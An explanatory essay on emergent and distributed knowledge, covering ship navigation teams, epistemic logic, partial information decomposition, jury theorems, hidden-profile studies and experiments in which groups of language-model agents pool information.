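# Emergent knowledge in distributed systems: how a whole can know what none of its parts represents

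## What it means for a whole to know more than its parts

Emergent knowledge is information or skill that a whole system reliably uses although none of its parts carries it alone. Economists look for it in market prices, biologists in ant colonies and brains, and computer scientists in trained neural networks. These systems have little in common physically and work by different mechanisms, so we call a part of any of them a component, whether it is a trader, an animal, or a neuron.

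Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe a simple case, the routine that the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins recorded aboard the USS Palau, a helicopter carrier, as it came into San Diego harbour. A team of up to ten people works out the ship's position about every three minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, together take the compass bearings of three landmarks and report them over an intercom. A recorder logs the bearings and repeats them aloud. A plotter draws each one on the chart as a line through its landmark, and the lines cross at the ship's position.

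No single bearing contains the position. It only places the ship somewhere along a line, and the sailor who takes it need not think even of that. For the observer, as Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, point out, a bearing may be no more than three digits on a scale. The plotter does end up knowing where the ship is, so this is not a case in which nobody ever knows. But for some seconds in every cycle the position exists only across several readings that several people hold, and nobody on the team is aware of the entire process while it runs. (In open water one navigator does the whole job alone. Near land the calculations can become too much for one person.)

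In the minimal sense, a system knows a fact when its behaviour reliably depends on that fact. The Palau case meets this definition because, if the ship had been two hundred metres further west, the bearings would have been different, the lines would have crossed elsewhere, and the officer steering by the chart would have had reason to order a different course. The word "reliably" rules out lucky guesses, but the definition doesn't require awareness, belief or reasons. The standard is low enough that a thermostat meets it with respect to the temperature of a room. We can test whether a system meets it by changing the fact, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match. Philosophers have stricter senses of knowledge, and whether any whole satisfies those is a separate and harder question.

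### Pooling, interaction and storage in connections

A whole can come to know more than its components in at least three ways.

The ship is an example of pooling. Each component holds a piece of information relevant to the answer, and some procedure combines the pieces. Each piece could be found by examining its component alone. Votes, averages and prices work like this, at least in part.

Sometimes no part holds even a piece of what the whole knows. Suppose an ant colony has a short and a long route to the same food. The ants that happen to take the short route return sooner, so scent builds up on it faster, more ants follow the stronger scent, and soon most of them go the short way. No ant measures or compares the routes. The comparison arises from the interaction between the ants and the trail.

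A trained neural network stores its information in the connections between its units. The units all carry out much the same simple operation, and whether a network recognises faces or translates French depends mostly on the strength of those connections. Examining a single unit by itself would reveal very little about which of the two networks it came from.

Real systems combine these arrangements. Traders bring separate information to a market but also watch one another, and a brain plausibly uses all three arrangements at once. The distinction still matters because each arrangement fails for different reasons and has to be inspected differently.

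### Distributed knowledge

Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with who knows what, has an exact theory of pooled knowledge. Suppose Anne knows that the bridge is closed. Bill has not heard about the bridge, but he knows that if it is closed, the ferry is running. Neither knows that the ferry is running, but logicians say that the two have distributed knowledge that it is. Informally, a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything each member knows would know that fact (Halpern and Moses, 1990, *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*).

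The formal version uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. In the typical reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, an agent knows a statement when it is true in every world that the agent's information doesn't rule out. Two statements, one about the bridge and one about the ferry, give four worlds, since each statement can be true or false.

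| World | Anne | Bill | Anne and Bill together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge closed, ferry running (the actual world) | open | open | open |
| Bridge closed, ferry not running | open | ruled out | ruled out |
| Bridge open, ferry running | ruled out | open | ruled out |
| Bridge open, ferry not running | ruled out | open | ruled out |

Anne has two possible worlds left, and the ferry is not running in one of them, so she does not know that it is running. Bill has three left, and he does not know either, because the ferry is not running in the last of them. Only one world remains in both columns, and the ferry is running in that world, so Anne and Bill's combined information is enough to establish that it is running.

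In general, each agent *a* has an accessibility relation R_a, which links a world *w* to every world *v* that *a* cannot rule out when *w* is the actual one. The relation for a group G is the intersection of its members' relations:

R_G = the set of pairs (*w*, *v*) that belong to R_a for every *a* in G.

The group has distributed knowledge of a statement at world *w* when the statement is true in every world *v* that R_G links to *w*. A world is possible for the group only if no member can rule it out.

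Pooling what people know means intersecting the sets of worlds they cannot exclude, since fewer open worlds mean more knowledge. People often describe distributed knowledge as the union of what the members know, which is wrong, or at best loose. "The ferry is running" follows from what Anne and Bill know together, but it would not appear on a combined list of what each of them knows. Taking the union of the accessibility relations is also wrong. *Field Knowledge as a Dual to Distributed Knowledge* (2024) notes that this union yields mutual knowledge, i.e. what every member already knows. In the example, uniting Anne's open worlds with Bill's brings back all four, and only trivialities are true in all four.

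A group can have distributed knowledge that doesn't follow from the list of what its members know. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) compares the intersection definition with a rival on which a fact counts only if it follows from statements that members know and could say to each other. Every fact that meets the rival definition also meets the intersection definition, but not vice versa. In the paper's example, no sentence of the logic can tell two worlds apart, but one agent can exclude the first and another can exclude the second. Together they can exclude both worlds on the intersection definition but not on the rival, because neither agent can express what it excludes. For similar reasons, no formula about what each individual knows can define distributed knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Philosophical Aspects of Multi-Modal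 Logic* shows.

Which definition is better seems to depend on the use. Galimullin and Kuijer decline to choose, and sort out twelve variants. The sayable version has some appeal when the system is a group of people around a table. Ants and neurons do not exchange sentences, so the intersection looks like the better fit for them, because it leaves open how information gets from one component to another.

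### Information that nobody uses

The definition depends only on what Anne and Bill's combined information rules out, so they never have to meet, and no one has to combine it. Halpern and Moses, writing about networks of computers, use the example of deadlock, in which three programs each hold a file and wait for the file that the next one holds. Each program's state includes only its own file and its wait, but the three states together entail that none of the programs will ever move. The system therefore has distributed knowledge of the deadlock from the start. The programs still go on waiting, just as they would if the next program were merely slow, until a detection procedure collects the states and some processor knows that they are deadlocked.

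In an example from science, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed in 1986 that articles on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, and articles on dietary fish oil discussed the same properties of blood, although the two literatures were barely connected. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical study lent the idea some support. His proposal was a conjecture, not a deduction, so it fits the logician's definition only roughly. Still, *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois, 2026) lists Swanson's "undiscovered public knowledge" among the origins of the concept, along with Friedrich Hayek's case against central economic planning.

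Some statements that a group knows only collectively become false when its members share what they know. One example is "the bridge is closed and Carl does not know it". Dora knows that the bridge is closed, and Carl knows that he does not know it, so their combined knowledge implies the whole statement. Once Dora tells Carl, the statement becomes false, and the two can learn at most that it *was* true.

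Distributed knowledge requires only that the information be available within the group, so it differs from emergent knowledge, which is defined behaviourally and requires the system to act on that information. A group also has distributed knowledge of anything that a single member knows, so distributed knowledge does not imply that the parts are ignorant. The logic is all or nothing, since a world is either open or ruled out, whereas voters and traders mostly have partial evidence. The graded counterpart is synergy, which is information about a target that several components carry jointly and none carries alone.

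### No single component, or no smaller group

"None of the parts knows it" can mean that no single component has the information, which is the weak claim, or that no proper subset of the components has it, which is the strong claim and makes every component necessary. The two claims are equivalent when the only components are Anne and Bill. With three or more components, the weak claim can be true when the strong one is false, and people easily mistake proof of the weak claim for proof of the strong one.

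The 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research illustrates the difference. The association divided the decryption key among three trustees, all of whom had to take part before anyone could read the result. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) reports that one trustee lost his share, so the association had to void the vote and hold it again. For the repeat, as heise online's *WTF* also reports, it changed the rule so that any two of the three keys would be enough. The strong claim held under the old rule, but only the weak claim holds under the new one, which is why the result can now be read even if one key is lost.

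(The logician would object that the encrypted ballots already fix the outcome, so that by the possible-worlds definition anyone who holds them knows it. That is correct, and it exposes a limit of the definition. Halpern and Moses acknowledge that knowledge in their sense does not depend on computing power. The trustees' ignorance depends on little else.)

The ship's position is another case where only the weak claim is true. Any two bearings locate the ship. The team takes a third because three lines form a small triangle on the chart, and a wrong bearing makes the triangle visibly larger. Seifert and Hutchins found that the teams they watched made errors at surprisingly high rates but detected virtually all of them. The teams could not tolerate such errors if the position needed every reading.

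Both claims depend on what counts as a component. If two of the trustees are treated as one office, that office can read the result by itself under the two-of-three rule, so even the weak claim fails. More generally, Halpern and Moses equate a group's distributed knowledge with what one imaginary agent would know if it had all the members' information. If the whole group counts as one component, then that component has all the group's knowledge and there is no puzzle. At the other extreme, each digit of each bearing could count as a component, and then any one component would contain almost nothing. A claim about parts and wholes therefore has to specify its components before it can be true or false.

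### The parts of a neural network

An artificial neural network is a calculation made of many small steps of the same kind. Each step is performed by a unit, or neuron, which takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of the connection it arrives through), adds up the results, often with a fixed offset, and sends on the total. In one common design, the unit sends zero if the total is negative. The number a unit sends on for a given input is its activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

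A toy network shows how a rule can be stored in the connections between units. Two switches each give 1 when on and 0 when off. Unit A adds the two values. Unit B adds them, subtracts 1, and gives 0 if the result is negative. The output is A's activation minus twice B's.

- Neither switch on: A = 0, B = 0, output 0.
- One switch on: A = 1, B = 0, output 1.
- Both on: A = 2, B = 1, output 0.

The network detects that exactly one switch is on. If the weight from B to the output is changed from −2 to −1, the output becomes 1 when both switches are on, and the network now detects that at least one is on. Units A and B and their activations are the same as before, so the rule changed only because one connection did. But the −2 does not express the original rule either, because someone who saw that number without the rest of the network could not tell what it was for.

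In a real network, the weights are set by training rather than chosen by a person. Training starts with random weights. A computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this an enormous number of times. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

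A language model is a neural network that has learned in this way to predict the next fragment of a text from everything before it. Chat assistants are language models with further training. Large language models have many billions of weights. Their layers contain ordinary neurons, which work on one position in the text at a time, and usually attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one. An attention head computes how much each earlier position matters to the current one and brings forward a weighted mixture of their information, so a name in the first paragraph can affect a word in the fifth.

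That leaves several candidates for the component: a weight, a neuron, an attention head, or a layer. Whether the weak claim is true can depend on which one we choose. Anything in the input that affects the prediction must pass through the full set of activations at every stage of the calculation. If a component is that full set, some component always carries that information, and the weak claim is false. For a single neuron or attention head, the claim may well be true, but we have to measure to find out.

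## Measuring information that only the parts together carry

We can measure what a component tells us about something by how much our uncertainty shrinks when we look at the component. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is easier to guess, so the uncertainty about it is only 0.469 bits. The general formula is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

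where p(y) is the probability that Y takes the value y. The mutual information between a source X and a target Y is the uncertainty about Y minus the uncertainty that remains, on average, when we know X:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) point out in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* that the mutual information between two variables is zero only when they are independent, so it picks up relationships that an ordinary correlation would miss.

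Mutual information becomes less informative when there are several sources. Suppose one letter contains an encrypted message and a second contains the instructions for decrypting it. Neither letter is any use alone. If both letters instead contain the same message in plain text, either one is enough. In both cases the two letters together provide the whole message, so their joint mutual information with it is the same.

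An older measure, interaction information, was supposed to tell such cases apart. For two sources it equals synergy minus redundancy, and Williams and Beer (2010) showed in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* that the two can cancel. A system with half a bit of synergy and half a bit of redundancy scores zero, as if its parts did not interact. With three sources, the score is +1 bit both when we need all three to work out the target and when all three are copies of it.

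### Partial information decomposition

Williams and Beer proposed splitting the joint information into parts instead. Two sources may provide the same information about the target (redundant), one may provide information that the other does not (unique), or the pair may provide information that neither provides alone (synergistic). In symbols:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁

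I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual informations, which we can compute. But there are three equations and four unknowns, so we need one more rule, usually a definition of redundancy. The simplest is the minimum rule, which sets Red to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). (Williams and Beer's own rule takes the minimum separately for each value of the target and then averages. It gives the same results in the three cases below.)

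Under the minimum rule, the synergy between two components equals the information they provide together minus the larger of the amounts they provide separately. It is therefore positive exactly when neither component alone provides all the information that the two provide together.

| Target | Each input alone | Both inputs | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
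| AND | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Copied inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*All figures are in bits, under the minimum rule.*

The toy network with two switches computes exclusive-or, since its output is 1 when exactly one switch is on. If each switch is independently on or off with equal probability, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the output. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't reduce that uncertainty, because the other is still equally likely to be on or off. The two positions together determine the output, so the whole bit is synergy.

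The output of an AND gate is 1 only if both inputs are 1. That happens a quarter of the time, so the uncertainty about the output is 0.811 bits. If one input is 0, the output is 0 and no uncertainty remains. If that input is 1, the output equals the other input, so a full bit of uncertainty remains. On average half a bit remains, so each input provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about the output. Under the minimum rule, all 0.311 bits are redundant, which leaves 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits of synergy.

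When the second input is a copy of the first and the target is their shared value, either input alone provides the whole bit about the target, and the other adds nothing.

### Disagreement about redundancy

Proposed measures of synergy agree on exclusive-or but not on AND. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) argues that two independent inputs have nothing in common, so their redundancy must be zero, which leaves each input with 0.311 bits of unique information and a synergy of only 0.189 bits. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) finds a redundancy of 0.311 bits and attributes it to the gate, not the inputs. This makes some sense, because a 0 on either input rules out the same output, 1.

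Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, work through a method that gives an answer in between. It defines synergy as the most we could learn about the target from a signal that reveals nothing about either input on its own. For AND, the best such signal is whether the inputs differ. The output is 0 if they differ, and equally likely to be 0 or 1 if they match. Knowing this signal reduces the uncertainty about the output from 0.811 bits to an average of 0.5 bits, so the synergy is 0.311 bits.

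These differences matter more when the components hold separate facts. Suppose Anne knows whether the bridge is closed and Bill knows whether it is raining. The two facts are unrelated, each has even odds, and the target is both facts together. Anne and Bill each provide 1 bit, and together they provide 2. The minimum rule counts 1 bit as redundant, although they know nothing in common, and therefore 1 bit as synergistic, although combining the two facts reveals nothing further. Most people would say that each has 1 bit of unique information. The identity axiom gives that answer because it sets the redundancy in such cases equal to the mutual information between the sources, which is zero here.

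*Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no measure can satisfy both the identity axiom and Williams and Beer's axioms while keeping every term nonnegative. The counterexample has two fair bits and a third that records whether they differ, and the target is all three. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the total information is only 2 bits. But each bit duplicates information that the other two jointly provide, and the axioms turn these overlaps into three terms of 1 bit each. These terms add up to 3 bits, 1 more than the total, so another term must be −1 bit or lower.

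Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. The choice of approach can determine whether any synergy is found. In one test case in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026), the Hi-Fi measure gives zero redundancy and zero synergy, while every other measure in the comparison gives one bit of each. In *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*, Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026) call the existing decompositions underdetermined. They propose defining synergy as the distance between the system's actual probabilities and the nearest blend of two models, each of which lets only one source inform the target directly.

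### Testing a system that changes over time

An ant colony or a brain has no separate output line, so the natural target is its own future. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, offer a test that doesn't require anyone to choose a redundancy measure. We pick a variable V that describes the whole system, such as the centre of a flock, and ask how well its present value predicts its later value. Then we subtract what each part predicts about that later value:

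Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(part *j* now; V later).

If Ψ is positive, V carries information about the system's future that no single part carries. They call this causal emergence, but for observational data "causal" means only that one thing helps predict another.

Suppose a row of bits changes at random at every step, except that it keeps its parity (whether the number of ones is even or odd) nine times in ten. The present parity then provides 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the next parity. No single bit provides any information about the next parity, so Ψ is 0.531.

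Ψ can understate synergy when the parts share information, because it subtracts the shared information once for every part. Suppose three components each have a private random bit and a copy of one common bit. Let V consist of the common bit and the parity of the private bits, and suppose both stay the same over time. V predicts 2 bits about its own future, and each component predicts 1 bit, the common one, so Ψ = 2 − 3 = −1. But the parity is a full bit of synergy, since it can't be worked out from any one component, so a negative score is inconclusive.

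Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* by adding back the over-subtracted redundancy. Their first correction adds the information that all *n* parts share, multiplied by *n* − 1. In the example, that is 2 × 1 bit, which raises the score from −1 to 1, the amount of synergy we put in. But to compute the correction we have to choose a redundancy measure, so the disagreement about AND gates applies here too.

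Rosas and colleagues tried the uncorrected test on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and form stable moving shapes. They set two of these shapes to collide on a board of 225 cells and took V to be the types of shape present. The score was 0.58, so the types of shape on the board predict the types after the collision better than the cells do when we measure each cell's information separately and add it up.

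They also simulated flocks of ten birds, with V as the centre of the flock. The score was positive only when the birds avoided each other moderately. With strong avoidance, the flock broke up and its centre no longer predicted much. With no avoidance, the centre was highly predictable, but individual birds carried so much of the information that the score fell below zero. That negative score could mean that the tight flock had no synergy, or just that it had a lot of redundancy.

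### Should claims of emergence in AI require synergy?

Riedl and Rosas argue that AI researchers use "emergence" and "synergy" too loosely for anyone to compare or dispute their claims. Researchers apply the words to language models with skills that nobody can trace to a component, to groups of AI agents that outperform each member, and to people who do better with an AI than either does alone. Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

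I think this improves on current usage, because anyone who claims synergy has to name the parts and the target, and the claim can turn out to be false. I'm not sure how much it settles.

Riedl and Rosas accept that no redundancy measure is best in general. They advise researchers to choose one that suits the problem and to report a second from a different family, and they say many of the measures agree in practice. All three of their main applications use the minimum rule, which gives an upper bound on redundancy. By the equations above, synergy rises with redundancy, so the rule also gives the highest synergy figure. A positive result under it may therefore mean only that the parts hold unrelated facts, as Anne and Bill do.

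The full decomposition also quickly becomes unmanageable as sources are added. With three sources, the terms include combinations such as "available either from the first source or from the other two together", and *Multivariate information measures* (2011) counts 18 terms in all. Five sources have 7,579 terms and six have nearly eight million. Riedl and Rosas put the practical limit at about six variables, and suggest that researchers with larger systems compute only selected terms, use summary scores, or decompose small groups and combine the results. The study of attention heads that they discuss, for example, scores the heads in pairs. A search through pairs would miss the parity of three bits, because no pair carries any information about it, and Riedl and Rosas acknowledge this blind spot.

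The choice of parts can change how much of the information is synergistic, from all of it to none. In the toy network, if the parts are the two switches, all the information about the output is synergistic. Suppose the parts are instead units A and B, one layer along in the same network. A's activation is 1 exactly when the output is 1, and 0 or 2 otherwise, so A alone provides the whole bit and there is no synergy. Riedl and Rosas concede that their theory doesn't supply the parts, the target or the timescale. They want researchers to justify each choice and try at least one alternative, as the experiment with groups of AI agents does by using three targets.

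Their discussion of people working with an AI shows how much can depend on these choices. They use data from a study by Riedl and Weidmann in which people answered questions alone and with an AI's help. People did better with the AI even on questions it could not solve alone. Riedl and Rosas argue that the AI has almost no information of its own about the outcome in such cases, so when the questions are also hard for the person, the improvement must be nearly all synergy. I am not convinced, because an AI that gets a question wrong may still contribute information of its own, for example by mentioning the right formula or ruling out a wrong answer.

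They also consider that the AI may only remind people of things they already know, and reply that this is synergy by definition, because the knowledge doesn't show up in the person's solo answers. That follows if the "part" is the solo answer, but if the part is what the person knows, the information was already in one part.

The most basic difficulty with using synergy as a test for emergent knowledge is that an exclusive-or gate passes. All of its information is synergistic, and no system could have a higher proportion. The gate also "knows" whether exactly one input is on, in the minimal sense in which a thermostat knows the temperature, but hardly anyone would call this emergent knowledge worth studying. Synergy therefore can't be sufficient for knowledge in any richer sense.

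Riedl and Rosas write "only if", which makes synergy a necessary condition and leaves room for others, but later in the paper they say that the criterion "requires only Syn > 0" and treat a positive remainder as enough. Likewise, in the 2020 theory, a system has an emergent feature if and only if its parts have synergy about its future.

They do answer two other objections. The first is that simpler measures would do. They reply that researchers may keep using simpler measures, and that the decomposition explains what those measures capture. The second is that language models, groups of agents and human-AI teams are different phenomena. They reply that a shared framework produces predictions across all three, and that these predictions may fail. Both replies are reasonable, but neither helps with the problem the gate raises.

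### Abilities that appear with scale

"Emergent abilities" usually means something else in AI research. In *Emergent abilities of large language models* (2022), Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On some tasks, performance stayed near chance until models reached a certain size, then rose sharply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, that the way researchers score answers can create the jump. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 0.1%. At 80% per digit the score is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. Accuracy per digit improves gradually, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. If researchers gave credit for each correct digit, the jump would disappear.

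This shows that the score can rise suddenly without a sudden change in the model, but not that every such rise comes from the scoring. Sometimes the all-or-nothing score is also the one we care about, as with a password, which fails if one digit is wrong. In 2026 Riedl and Rosas still say only that these abilities "can be artifacts of the evaluation metric", which seems to me about as much as the 2023 argument supports.

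The two kinds of emergence are independent. Wei and colleagues compare larger models with smaller ones, whereas measures of synergy compare a whole with its own parts. The toy network has synergy between its inputs, although its size never changed. An ability could also appear abruptly in a large model yet depend on a single attention head. Riedl and Rosas count it as an advantage that their notion doesn't depend on how performance is scored, but this is only partly true. Someone still has to choose the target, and if the target is whether the answer was right, the scoring rule determines which answers count as right.

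### Efficient but fragile

If ten components each hold a copy of the same bit, we can lose any nine and still have the bit, but we have used ten components to store it. If the bit is instead the parity of ten independent components, losing any one of them destroys it completely.

In return, the same ten components carry 1,023 different yes-or-no facts, one for the parity of each non-empty group. All but ten of these require reading more than one component. Riedl and Rosas call synergy efficient for a similar reason, because the number of possible joint terms grows far faster than the number of components. The ten components still hold only ten bits in total, though, and anyone who knows ten suitably chosen parities can work out the other 1,013.

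Sas and colleagues expect living things to have redundancy because it is protective. Riedl and Rosas cite evidence that redundancy dominates in the human brain's sensory and motor areas, while synergy is concentrated in regions linked to higher cognition.

Three or more components can carry information both synergistically and redundantly. When the cryptologists' association required all three keys, the information was purely synergistic. Under its two-of-three rule, each pair of keys is synergistic, and the pairs are redundant with one another. Williams and Beer's decomposition has a separate term for this combination.

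## Averaging, voting and discussion

The simplest way to pool what people know is to count votes. Suppose a group faces a yes-or-no question, each member is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. With three members, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), so it is right 64.8% of the time. The same calculation gives about 75% for 11 members and 98% for 101.

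The French mathematician Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem in 1785. If the members of a group are independent and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. In a group of 101 whose members are each right 60% of the time, a single vote gives 0.029 bits of information about the answer, while the majority verdict gives about 0.85. If each member is right only 40% of the time, larger groups are less likely to reach the right answer, and the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

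Averages of numerical estimates work in the same way, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. In *Vox Populi* (1907), Francis Galton analysed 787 tickets from a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed how much an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, an error of less than 1%. The mean, which Galton gave in a later letter, was 1,197. He preferred the middle guess because a majority would vote against any other figure as too high or too low.

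### Errors that people share

Galton's visitors came close, but one competition can't show how often crowds do. That depends largely on whether their errors are independent. Suppose each of *n* judges makes an error with variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

Var(average) = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

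The second term shrinks as the crowd grows, but the first does not. With ρ = 0.1, the variance can never fall below 0.1σ², which is what ten independent judges would achieve. Ten judges with this correlation reduce the variance as much as about 5.3 independent ones, a hundred as much as 9.2, and a thousand as much as 9.9. A correlation of 0.1 is not high, and the guesses of people who read the same newspaper could easily be more correlated than that. The formula also leaves out any bias that everyone shares. If all the visitors tend to guess 50 pounds too high, adding more visitors will not reduce that error.

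When a group votes, shared errors can make it less accurate than its individual members. Suppose each member is right 80% of the time on easy questions and 40% of the time on misleading ones, and there are equally many of each. Each member is then right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote of 101 members gets almost every easy question right but only about 2% of the misleading ones, so it is right about 51% of the time. The members err independently on any given question, but their errors are correlated over the whole set because the misleading questions make every member more likely to be wrong.

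*Jury Theorems* calls the independence assumption "highly problematic". Without it, we can't infer that a group is reliable from its size and its members' average accuracy. The independence condition also applies to a language model that outperforms the people it learned from by averaging out their errors.

### Facts that a vote leaves out

A vote counts members' conclusions but not the facts behind them, so it can mislead when members know different things. Suppose three people are choosing between two candidates, A and B. A has six merits, and each person knows a different two. B has three merits, which everyone knows. Each person sees two reasons for A and three for B, so all three vote for B, even though together they know six reasons for A and only three for B.

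Adding more voters with the same kind of evidence would only make the majority for B larger. Discussion should help, since even two members who shared all their facts would count four merits for A and three for B. Social psychologists call this situation a hidden profile, because no member can tell from their own facts which option is better.

Discussion often fails to reveal it, partly for a statistical reason. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact that they know. A merit of B, which three people could mention, then has about a 66% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7³), while a merit of A, which only one could mention, has a 30% chance. The members also start out in agreement, so they have little reason to keep looking for facts.

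Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden-profile method in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), in which groups of four students chose among candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers created a hidden profile by dividing up the facts so that no member could see who was best, only 18% did. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 such studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups with full information. The groups also mentioned more of the facts that everyone knew than of those that only one member knew, by two standard deviations.

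In epistemic logic terms, these groups have distributed knowledge that A has more merits. Most of them never act on it, so it isn't emergent knowledge.

### Hidden profiles for AI agents

Developers now build groups of AI agents in which several copies of a language model, each with its own instructions and information, exchange messages and then decide. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests whether such groups can solve hidden profiles.

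In one task, four agents must choose whether to evacuate people to a hill, a town reached through a tunnel, or a city across a bridge. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails up the hill, and that the town and the city are ready to help. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. These two facts rule out the bridge only when combined. The third agent knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck, which together suggest that the tunnel is impassable. Ruling out both routes takes all four private facts, so no smaller group has the full case for the hill. The agents don't know that they have different information.

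Li and colleagues gave three tasks of this kind to people and to agents running GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The share of people who chose correctly rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% among people who had all the facts from the start, so discussion closed a little over half of the gap. For the GPT-4.1 agents, accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% for agents with all the facts, so discussion closed less than a third of the gap.

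The full benchmark has 65 tasks and covers 15 models. On average, groups were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups and about 98% with full information. Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of them, and a task qualified only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. But the selection did not determine the scores after discussion, which show how much information the agents pooled. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

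To find out why groups failed, Li and colleagues forced every agent to disclose everything it knew in the first round. On 18 of the tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Evidently the agents could combine the facts once they had them, and the groups had failed because the agents didn't share all the facts. Telling agents to share all their information worked less well than forcing them to. GPT-4.1 agents given that instruction reached only 46.7% on the original three tasks.

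A short procedure did nearly as well as forced disclosure in some cases. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Then each summarised the evidence and voted. Accuracy on the same 18 tasks rose to between 73% and 80% for the three models tested. The size of these improvements is uncertain because the starting scores seem unusually low. Gemini 2.5 Flash groups scored 55% on the whole benchmark but 17.3% on these tasks, even though the researchers had picked 15 of the 18 at random. Accuracy under both procedures was still well above 55%.

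Other changes had mixed effects. Instructing one agent in four to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Accuracy improved with longer discussions up to 15 rounds, but was lower at 20. Li and colleagues also conclude that larger groups do worse, since discussion added 35 percentage points with three agents and less than one with seven. This evidence is weaker, because groups of different sizes worked on different tasks, and every group size except four agents had only five to seven tasks.

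### Guessing a number together

Agents can also coordinate without exchanging facts. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

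The obvious strategy, halving the range of one's own possible guesses each round, fails if every agent uses it. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 137. If they all guess 13, the sum is 130, too low, and if they all guess 14, it is 140, too high. The group can alternate between these sums forever. To succeed, some agents have to guess differently from others, for example seven guessing 14 and three guessing 13.

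Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 under each of three prompts. The first prompt gave only the rules and the halving strategy. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, job and personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement it.

Riedl tested for synergy in two ways, and the evidence depended a good deal on the measure. The first was the whole-minus-parts test described earlier, with the group's error as the whole-system variable. The second measured how well the guesses of two agents together predicted the pair's next guesses. Both gave evidence of synergy under all three prompts. On the first test, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% threshold, no more than chance would produce, although the 600 results combined were highly significant. On the second, 32% of groups passed, but the share was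 lowest, at 18%, under the prompt meant to help agents complement one another. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and compared them with simulated agents that do not coordinate, only the groups with that prompt showed synergy.

The prompts had clearer effects on the agents' roles. Agents with personas more often settled into stable differences, such as consistently guessing low, and the instruction to think about others made this more common. It didn't seem to matter which personas they had. The guesses of three agents helped predict the group's next error only under the third prompt. Even then, a third agent's guess added almost nothing to the prediction from the best pair, so the coordination was mostly between pairs.

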